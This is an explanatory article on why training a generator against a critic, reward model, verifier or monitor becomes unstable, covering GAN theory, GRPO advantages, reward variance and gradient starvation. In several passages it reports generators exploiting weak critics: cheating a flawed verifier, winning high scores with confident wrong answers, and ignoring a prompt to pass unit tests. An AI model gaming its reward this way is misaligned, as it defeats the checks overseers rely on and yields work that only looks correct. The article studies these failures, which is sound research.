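# Training instability when a generator is trained against a critic or monitor

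## What is a generator-critic setup, and when is it unstable?

In machine learning, a generator-critic setup trains one model on the judgements of another. The generator produces outputs such as images, essays or proofs. The critic scores them, and training adjusts the generator to raise its scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known version, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. Developers of language models use related setups to train on human preferences, mathematics and code.

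In a generator-critic setup, one model (the generator) produces outputs and a second (the critic) evaluates them. For example, a language model might write solutions to maths problems while a second model scores each one. The generator is called a policy in reinforcement learning papers and a prover in papers on verification games. There are several kinds of critic. A discriminator estimates whether a person or the generator wrote the solution. A reward model, trained on people's preferences or labels, scores its quality. A verifier judges whether it is correct. A critique model describes its specific faults, and a monitor checks for misbehaviour, such as copying the result from a leaked answer key. In each case, the critic only estimates the ground truth, which is the quality the designers want, here a correct and honestly derived solution.

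Training is unstable when the generator fails to reach the intended outcome, or reaches it but doesn't stay there. How likely this is depends a good deal on where the critic comes from and how its output is passed to the generator.

### How setups differ

Some critics never change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a very simple one. For maths problems, the model must put its final answer in a box, and a rule compares that answer with the known one. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models in this part of training because they had seen them exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model on preferences and then freeze it while the generator learns.

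Co-training updates both models. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a maths generator and a verifier that alternate, each training for a number of steps. The verifier marks each step of a solution and gives an overall verdict, which is rewarded when it matches the answer key. The argument for co-training is that a frozen critic keeps its faults while the generator moves towards outputs that were absent from the critic's training. But a critic that is still training can go wrong mid-run, as this one did. Early on, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly collapsed into calling every solution incorrect. If nine solutions in ten are wrong, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right nine times in ten. The researchers fixed this by giving extra weight to the rarer correct solutions.

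Critics also differ in what they compare the output with. A discriminator needs human examples, while a verifier needs some way to establish correctness, and the two signals reward different behavior. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair buggy Python programs, using each signal alone and then both together. With only unit tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although its prompt told it not to. With only a discriminator, it made small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy did not improve. When they multiplied the two signals, so that the discriminator's score counted only for repairs that passed the tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

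*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the two signals inside the critic. Its discriminator scores short slices of a maths solution. It gets one reward for telling the generator's slices from reference slices and another when its slice scores agree with the correctness of the final answer. The trained 7-billion-parameter generator scored 61.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, compared with 54.0% for the starting model. This comparison does not isolate what the discriminator contributed.

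The last difference is the form of the training signal. An image generator outputs a grid of real numbers, and the critic is a differentiable function of that grid, so backpropagation gives the derivative of the critic's score with respect to every pixel and, through the pixels, every parameter of the generator. This does not work for text, because a language model samples discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and that step is not differentiable. The critic instead provides a single number, a reward, and the training algorithm has to estimate from many samples which token choices raised it.

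A recent exception is *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026), which uses a model that refines continuous representations of all its tokens together and picks the tokens only at the end. Han, Hu and Liu train a critic alongside it to predict, from the unfinished representations, whether a verifier will accept the final answer, and they backpropagate through that critic. On Game24, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, while the same model trained on rewards alone reached 47.4%. On Sudoku, the advantage over rewards alone was under one point, and a simpler version of the critic did worse than rewards alone. The model has only 105 million parameters, and ordinary token-by-token language models still learn from rewards.

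### The GAN objective

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of human-written solutions, $p_{\text{gen}}$ the distribution of the generator's, and $D(x)$ the probability that the discriminator assigns to "a person wrote $x$". Goodfellow and colleagues define the value

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

Training the discriminator raises $V$, and training the generator lowers it. The first term is large when human solutions score near 1, and the second is large when generated solutions score near 0. The generator can influence only the second term.

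Now freeze the generator and find the best discriminator against it. Written as a sum over possible outputs, the value is

$$V=\sum_x \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big].$$

An unrestricted discriminator can set $D(x)$ separately for each $x$, so each term has its own maximum. Write $a=p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b=p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ and $y=D(x)$. The derivative of $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y-b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y=a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum:

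$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

Suppose a particular proof by induction makes up 30% of the human solutions to a problem and 10% of the generator's. The optimal discriminator gives that proof a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the generator responds by producing it 60% of the time, the proof's score falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33, even though the proof is the same. The score measures how common an output is among human solutions relative to the generator's, not whether it is correct. For example, if 5% of human solutions contain a mistake that the generator never makes, the optimal discriminator gives solutions with that mistake a score of 1.

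When the generator matches the human distribution exactly, $p_{\text{gen}}=p_{\text{data}}$ and $D^*(x)=1/2$ everywhere. The value $V$ is then $\log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac12=-\log 4$, about −1.386. Programmers usually train the discriminator as a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated examples, and report its average cross-entropy loss, which is $-V/2$. With a perfect generator, that loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. An untrained discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every example has the same loss, so a loss of 0.693 is not enough to conclude that the generator has succeeded.

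Away from balance, substituting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives

$$V(D^*,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}}),$$

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 when they are identical to $\ln 2$ when they share no outputs at all. Against an optimal discriminator, then, the generator's training minimises this divergence.

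Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the procedure converges if both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and small updates act directly on the distribution $p_{\text{gen}}$. Real training meets none of these conditions. It updates network parameters instead of the distribution itself, and alternates a few discriminator steps (one, in the original experiments) with one generator step. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) found that the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better, even though one might expect more discriminator steps to bring practice closer to the proof.

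### Rewards, the KL penalty and the policy-gradient step

For a language model with a reward-giving critic, the usual objective is the one that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

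Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ a solution, $r$ the critic's score and $\pi_\theta$ the generator with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the generator before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's own outputs, and it grows as the generator moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly moving away is penalized.

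If the critic is fixed, the optimal generator's distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose the critic gives 1 to solutions it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts 10% of the reference model's solutions. With $\lambda=0.5$, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, and the critic accepts about 45% of the optimal generator's solutions. With $\lambda=0.1$, it accepts more than 99.9%. The KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the reference model in any direction, so it restrains both real improvements and exploits of the critic. Use of the penalty varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the KL term as part of the standard form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, while Han and colleagues found it unnecessary in their experiments.

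GRPO shows how a bare number can train a model. For one problem, the generator samples a group of solutions, say eight, and the critic scores them. Suppose it accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

The two accepted solutions get +1.73 and the six rejected ones −0.58. Leaving out some refinements, the algorithm then moves the parameters along

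$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x),$$

which makes the accepted solutions more probable and the rejected ones less so. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in an accepted solution gets a push in the same direction, a pointless detour included. *RL Tango*'s step-by-step marks are an attempt to aim the push better. A clipping rule also limits each update: once a token's probability has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set fraction, often around 20%, further movement on the same batch brings no gain.

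Advantages depend only on differences within the group. If the critic accepts all eight solutions, or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for problems that are much too easy or much too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, according to the textbook. One accepted solution in eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four in eight gets +1.00, so the rare success on a hard problem moves the model further.

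### Equilibrium, and who moves first

A fixed critic leaves only one player, and training is ordinary optimisation, however difficult. With a co-trained critic it becomes a game, and "where should training end up?" turns into a question about equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. For the GAN value it is a pair $(G^*,D^*)$ with

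$$V(D,G^*)\le V(D^*,G^*)\le V(D^*,G)$$

for every alternative $D$ and $G$. A generator that reproduces the human distribution, facing a discriminator that answers 1/2 to everything, meets the condition. No other discriminator does better against it, and a constant discriminator gives every generator the same value. That second half is weaker than it looks. The generator loses nothing by drifting away from this point until the discriminator has noticed and responded.

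The argument also assumes a generator that can reproduce the human distribution. Imagine that people solve a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and that a crude generator can only ever use one method. While it writes algebra, the optimal discriminator gives algebra a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and geometry a score of 1. The generator gains by switching to geometry. The discriminator's best scores then swap over, and the generator gains by switching back. No pair of choices is at rest, so this game has no Nash equilibrium. (Let the generator mix the two methods evenly and the equilibrium returns.)

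Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that the same thing happens in less artificial cases, such as bell-curve data that is more spread out than anything a constrained linear generator can produce. To test for it in practice, they trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image collections for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six runs the objective improved rapidly while the pictures lost their quality completely. The generators had therefore been producing good images without being at a Nash equilibrium, and the images had stayed good because the discriminator kept responding to the generator.

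A leader-follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium fits this better. One player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and gives its best reply. The GAN problem, $\min_G\max_D V(D,G)$, already has this form, with the generator as leader. If the crude generator above leads, it has to judge each method by the scores the discriminator will give after replying. Both methods then score the same, so the generator has no reason to switch, and the game has a leader-follower solution even though it has no Nash equilibrium.

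The outcome depends on which model commits first. If the discriminator does, the generator's best response is to produce only the outputs that score highest, as *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) derives. Goodfellow and colleagues warned from the start that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs. Alternating updates fall between the two orders, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, classes them as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) co-trains a critic with a reasoning model and takes half of the critic's training material from the generator's past outputs, so that the critic can still catch old tricks while it learns to catch new ones.

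Language-model games are often not zero-sum, unlike a GAN in its simplest form, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *RL Tango* rewards its verifier for judging correctly, so the generator and verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution. This removes one reason for the two to cycle, each adapting to the other without settling. The verifier can still judge badly, as it did when it called every solution incorrect for a time.

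### Instability and wrong objectives

If the critic gives its highest score to something undesirable, training can converge smoothly to a bad result. This can look like instability, but the fault is in the objective. Damani and colleagues deliberately built such a case, using a number puzzle with a flawed verifier that accepted certain cheats. Training on that verifier alone produced a model that cheated. Multiplying the verifier's score by the score of a discriminator trained on human solutions changed the objective, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

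Imagining a perfect optimiser helps distinguish instability from a wrong objective, because better optimisation would cure the instability but worsen the results of the wrong objective. Razin and colleagues make much the same distinction for reward models. A reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two outputs as the ground truth would, determines whether increasing its score improves the outputs. How quickly the score increases depends on how far apart the reward model scores the generator's likely outputs, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training extremely slow.

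The distinction is less clear with a co-trained critic, because the objective changes during the run. An exploit that would work indefinitely against a frozen critic may last only a few hundred steps before retraining removes it. A generator that exploits a weak critic also often improves before it gets worse, so the table below includes this failure because the generator comes near the intended outcome and then moves away from it.

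| Failure | What goes wrong | In the maths example |
|---|---|---|
| Critic too strong | It rejects everything the generator can currently produce with nearly equal confidence, so the learning signal shrinks towards zero | A nearly correct proof and a hopeless one both score close to 0 |
| Critic bound to a shortcut | One easy cue already gives it a low loss, and it stops learning the rest | It recognises human solutions by their length and ignores the algebra |
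| Critic too weak | The generator raises its score past the point where ground-truth quality starts to fall (over-optimisation) | Confident wording earns high scores for wrong answers |
| Circling | Each player keeps adapting to the other's latest move, and neither settles | The generator alternates between algebra and geometry as the critic marks down whichever is current |
| Collapse | The generator concentrates on a few kinds of output out of the many it should produce (mode collapse) | Every problem gets the same solution template |

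## Why can a near-perfect critic teach nothing?

A critic's scores can guide a generator only if the better outputs the generator can produce score higher than the worse ones. A maths critic that gives 0.01 to every flawed proof may be right each time, but a generator whose proofs are all flawed learns nothing from it. The problem arises differently in image GANs, where the generator receives the slope of the critic's score, than in most language-model training, where it receives only the score.

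### Why a perfect discriminator has no slope

Arjovsky and Bottou wanted to explain why a GAN generator's updates get worse as its discriminator gets better. They noticed that training a discriminator for long enough brought its error almost to zero, even when the generator's pictures looked good. By the formula for $V(D^*,G)$, this can happen only if the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\ln 2$, the value it has when the distributions of real and generated pictures don't overlap.

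Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometric. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour picture, which is a list of 12,288 numbers. Every possible picture is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. The generator has only 100 numbers to vary, so its pictures form a thin set in that space, like a bent wire in a room. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for networks made of standard layers. They also cite evidence that real pictures form a thin set, which is plausible because almost any grid of random pixels looks like static.

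Two thin sets in a large space hardly overlap. For example, two bent wires in a room usually don't touch, and two curves on a sheet of paper cross only at isolated points unless they follow the same path for a stretch. A tiny random shift would eliminate any shared stretch, so the proof excludes that case.

If the sets of real and generated pictures do not touch, a perfect discriminator is easy to construct. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between a real picture and a generated one. The discriminator $D$ equals 1 within $\delta/3$ of any real picture and 0 within $\delta/3$ of any generated picture, and changes smoothly in between. Because $D$ is constant around each generated picture, its derivative there is zero. The generator therefore gets no information about the direction of the real pictures, even if they are very close. If the sets cross, the same is true everywhere except at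 the crossings, which make up a zero share of the pictures.

A trained discriminator only approximates this perfect one, which is why the main theorem (Theorem 2.4) allows for an error. Write $g_\theta(z)$ for the picture that the generator makes from random input $z$. Suppose the trained $D$ differs from the perfect $D^*$ by less than $\epsilon$, counting both the error in its value and the error in its slope, and let $M$ limit how strongly the pictures respond to the generator's parameters. Then

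$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(g_\theta(z)))]\big\|<M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The proof uses the chain rule. The perfect discriminator's slope at a generated picture is 0, so the trained one's slope is at most $\epsilon$, and dividing by $1-D$ gives a value of at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. The gradient is therefore below about $0.11M$ when $\epsilon=0.1$ and about $0.001M$ when $\epsilon=0.001$. With this loss, the generator gets either a gradient from an inaccurate discriminator or almost no gradient.

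Training a discriminator to classify pictures does not directly control its slope, so the theorem alone doesn't show that ordinary training meets the demanding condition on the slope. Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by training a DCGAN, a standard image GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose pictures were very good. The norm of the generator's gradient fell by a factor of up to 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator iterations.

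In a normal run the generator also changes, so the discriminator rarely gets 4,000 iterations against a fixed one. Freezing the generator means that only the discriminator's training can explain the fall in the gradient. The result also depends on scores that flatten out at 0 and 1. Wasserstein critics, whose scores have no such limits, keep a useful gradient, and in some simple games training the critic to its optimum helps.

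### The saturating and non-saturating losses

Part of the vanishing comes from the formula for the generator's loss. A discriminator first computes an unlimited number $s$, the logit, and then converts it to a probability, $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of $D$ with respect to $s$ is $D(1-D)$, which gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-D)=-D,\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\big[-\log D\big]=-(1-D).$$

The generator minimises its loss, so both versions push the logit of a fake upwards. They differ in how hard they push:

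| Score $D$ of a fake | Size of derivative under $\log(1-D)$ | Size of derivative under $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The $\log(1-D)$ and $-\log D$ losses push the generator equally hard when the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.5. At a score of 0.001, $-\log D$ pushes 999 times as hard. The $\log(1-D)$ loss is called saturating because it pushes least on the fakes that the discriminator scores lowest, which most need to change. Goodfellow and colleagues switched to $-\log D$, the non-saturating loss, for this reason.

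However, the generator's gradient is the derivative with respect to the logit multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to the picture and by the slope of the picture with respect to the parameters. Under $-\log D$, the gradient with respect to the picture is $-\nabla D/D$. For a perfect discriminator, both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are zero at a fake, so for a nearly perfect one this is a ratio of two small errors. Suppose one fake has a score of 0.001 and a slope of 0.0005 in some direction, so $\nabla D/D$ is 0.5 in that direction. If a similar fake has a score of 0.0001 and a slope of −0.0005, its ratio is −5, which is ten times as large and has the opposite sign. The saturating loss would give a gradient of about 0.0005 in size for both fakes, too small to help or harm the generator much.

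Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors in $D$ and in its slope as independent Gaussian noise. Each coordinate of the generator's update then follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The average of many Cauchy draws is as spread out as a single draw, so a larger batch would not help. Because the distribution is centred on zero, capping the size of the updates would make their average zero.

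This noise model isn't realistic. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that it is too strong to assume the two errors are unrelated. Bell-curve errors around 0 would also make $D$ negative half the time, and a probability can't be negative. The frozen-generator test is better evidence. When they repeated it with $-\log D$, the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator trained, except for a generator that had already converged. In every case, updating the generator with these gradients made the pictures noticeably worse.

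They also worked out what the non-saturating loss optimises when the two distributions do overlap. Against an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}).$$

The minus sign means that the second term pushes the distributions apart. The first term heavily penalises outputs that look fake but hardly penalises leaving out whole kinds of real output, so it favours mode collapse.

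### When the score arrives as a reward

When the generator receives only the critic's score, the critic's slope doesn't matter. A unit test has no slope, since a program either passes or fails, but a generator can still learn from it if some of its programs pass and others fail. The generator can learn only if the outputs it is likely to produce get different scores.

Razin and colleagues measure this difference with the reward variance. For a problem $x$, a generator $\pi_\theta$ and a critic's score $r$, it is

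$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the generator's average score on the problem. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. For a test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that pass. It is 0.25 when half pass and 0.0099 when 1% pass.

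The policy gradient shows why this matters. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting the average score from each output's score leaves the expected update unchanged and makes sampled updates less noisy. If every likely output gets the average score, the gradient is zero. More generally, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the square root of the reward variance times the typical (root-mean-square) length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Reward variance differs from the variance of the sampled gradients, which is noise that training algorithms try to reduce.

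A small gradient at the start could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when the reward variance is low. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on some problem has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{L^2J^2}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

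Here $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the generator before training, $L$ is the maximum output length, $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters during the run, and $c$ depends only on $\gamma$ and the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies whether $\gamma$ is a rise in the critic's score or in the ground-truth reward, so a critic with low reward variance slows both.

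*MMR1* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, gives a lower limit on the expected improvement from a training step with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The improvement is at least proportional to the problem's reward variance, but high variance does not guarantee fast training. The improvement is also measured by the critic's score, so its value depends on the critic.

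### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

When the critic is a reward model, its accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, not on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a problem has 100 possible solutions, which form 4,950 pairs. One critic ranks every pair correctly, but its scores run only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Another scores the best solution near 1 and the other 99 near 0, in reverse order of quality, so it ranks only 99 pairs correctly, or 2%. Yet the generator learns to produce the best solution from the second critic, because that solution scores far above the rest, while the first critic's scores are so close together that they barely change the generator.

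Razin and colleagues prove a general version. For any starting generator, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the ground-truth reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by a given amount. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model under which the time is at most proportional to $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y|x)$, where $y$ is a sufficiently good output. At almost every level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, and they do not claim that it is usually slow with accurate ones.

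To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with several critics. They used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth, and trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and other outputs. These five ranked the generator's outputs correctly in 59% to 66% of pairs, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. They made it by multiplying the ground-truth scores by 0.001 on half of the problems, which kept the outputs in the same order but removed most of the gaps between their scores.

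The perfectly accurate critic raised the ground truth much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the six critics, starting variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the critic's own score after one epoch, and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth. Accuracy on the generator's outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in ground truth. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect critics even raised the ground truth more than training on the ground truth itself, which had a variance of 0.26. Such a lead may not last, because the ground truth levels off sooner under an imperfect critic and can then fall.

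The experiment used only six reward models, and one of them was built to give almost no signal on half of the problems. In four variations of the experiment, with a smaller generator and other changes, reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the ground-truth gain, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in the critic's own score. Reward variance therefore predicts how fast a score will rise well, but predicts whether the outputs will improve much less well. Accuracy also helped in these runs, because generators trained with the accurate reward models usually reached a given ground-truth level while moving less from their starting point.

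The theory assumes exact gradients, averaged over every possible output, and extremely small steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a tabular policy, in which each output has its own separate parameter. In such a model, raising the probability of one solution affects the others only by taking probability from them. A neural network shares parameters between outputs, so training on one algebraic proof can make similar proofs more likely. The experiments suggest that the effect also occurs without these simplifications, at least in small models. The generators had about 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the largest reward model had 8 billion.

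### Why the best critic depends on the generator

Reward variance is measured on the generator's own outputs, so it depends on the generator as well as the critic. Suppose a critic gives 1 to one algebraic solution and −1 to everything else. If a generator writes that solution half the time, the reward variance is 1. If another generator writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0004, and the minimum training time in the bound is about 14 times longer. If the second generator often writes a good geometric solution instead, a critic that rewards geometry will train it faster. Razin and colleagues use a similar pair of critics to prove that different generators can learn faster from different critics, even when both generators start with the same average quality.

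They then trained several language models with four public reward models. The table shows results for two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one they fine-tuned themselves and one its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The gain is the rise in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Variance, fine-tuned version | Gain, fine-tuned version | Variance, instruction-trained version | Gain, instruction-trained version |
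|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 0.280 | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 0.278 | 0.323 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 0.274 | 0.336 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for the fine-tuned version and the smallest for the other. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for both but was also the least accurate on their outputs. With the fine-tuned version, the score RM-Gemma-2B assigned rose by 0.898, while the ground-truth reward rose by only 0.274. These runs used RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same problem. When Razin and colleagues switched to GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the fine-tuned version, where the differences between critics were within the spread between runs. The ranking of critics can therefore depend on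 the training algorithm as well as the generator.

The generator also changes during training, so a critic's rewards can vary widely at first and later lose that variance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how this can happen even when the critic is the ground truth. Suppose a generator writes the best solution 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and otherwise one of many bad ones. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, averaging −0.62. In the simplest case they consider, the push on an output's logit is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). The push is $0.01\times1.62\approx0.016$ for the best solution and $0.2\times1.42=0.284$ for the mediocre one, over 17 times as much.

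The generator therefore moves towards the mediocre solution first, and the best one can become rarer. The reward variance is 0.54 at the start. If the generator comes to write the mediocre solution 99.9% of the time and the best one 0.1%, the variance falls to 0.00004 and training almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. A critic that wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest possible reward avoids the delay.

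Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect when trained to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only when the answer followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. This did not always happen, and half credit sometimes worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The proof covers a single problem and a model much simpler than a neural network, and it assumes exact gradients.

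Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on outputs the generator rarely produces have a negligible effect over a limited training time. Accuracy on a benchmark full of such outputs could therefore be a poor predictor of how a critic will perform in training. When they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the ground-truth gain stayed below 0.4. A version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually correlated better with the gain, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either.

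### Eight outputs with the same score

Small differences in score cause a further problem in real training, which estimates the gradient from a small sample. If the critic gives all eight proofs in a group a score of 0.01, GRPO makes no update, just as when the critic rejects them all. Groups with identical scores are common with hard problems. If 1% of a generator's outputs pass a test, about 92% of groups of eight contain no pass.

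Now suppose that one of the eight proofs scores 0.0101 instead. The mean is 0.0100125 and the standard deviation is about 0.000033. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the higher-scoring proof gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the critic had given that proof 1 and the other seven 0. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which can reduce the effect. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the +2.65 to about +0.66. Without any division, the higher-scoring proof's advantage would be 0.0000875.

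Dividing by the standard deviation helps if the difference of 0.0001 reflects a slightly better proof, because the generator can then learn something that would otherwise take very long to learn. If the difference comes from rounding or an irrelevant choice of words, the generator moves as far towards a random proof as it would towards a correct one. The next group may push it towards a different random proof. These pushes tend to cancel over many groups, but each one still changes the model.

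The theorems of Razin and colleagues concern the plain objective, so they do not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their test of the perfectly accurate, low-variance critic used RLOO, which in its basic form subtracts a baseline without this division, so GRPO might have narrowed the gap. They also considered multiplying all rewards by a constant. This raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in the sampled gradients, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. They suggest sampling more outputs for each problem, or training reward models to score good and bad outputs further apart.

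*ReDit* (2025) applies their argument to pass-or-fail rewards and proposes adding random noise to them, partly to increase their variance. The theorem gives little support for this, because zero-mean noise that is independent of the output leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Any benefit has to come from the noise's effect on sampled updates. When all eight outputs in a group fail, their rewards differ only because of the noise.

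None of this matters if the critic only chooses among finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a generator writes several solutions and the critic selects the one it scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this. A critic whose scores range only from 0.0100 to 0.0101 may be almost useless for training but still pick the best of eight proofs every time.

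## What is gradient starvation?

Gradient starvation happens when a network fails to learn some useful features because other features already give it a low loss. This can happen to a critic, since it is also a trained network. For example, a discriminator that can recognise human solutions by their length makes almost no errors, so its loss provides little gradient for learning any algebra.

### Frequent features and rare ones

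Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term. They studied networks that sort examples into two classes, which is also what a GAN discriminator does. In their analysis, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $q$ of those examples also contain a rare one. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so each is enough to identify the class by itself. Training stops when the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident about every example of the class. Its confidence in an input that has only the rare feature is then at most

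$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

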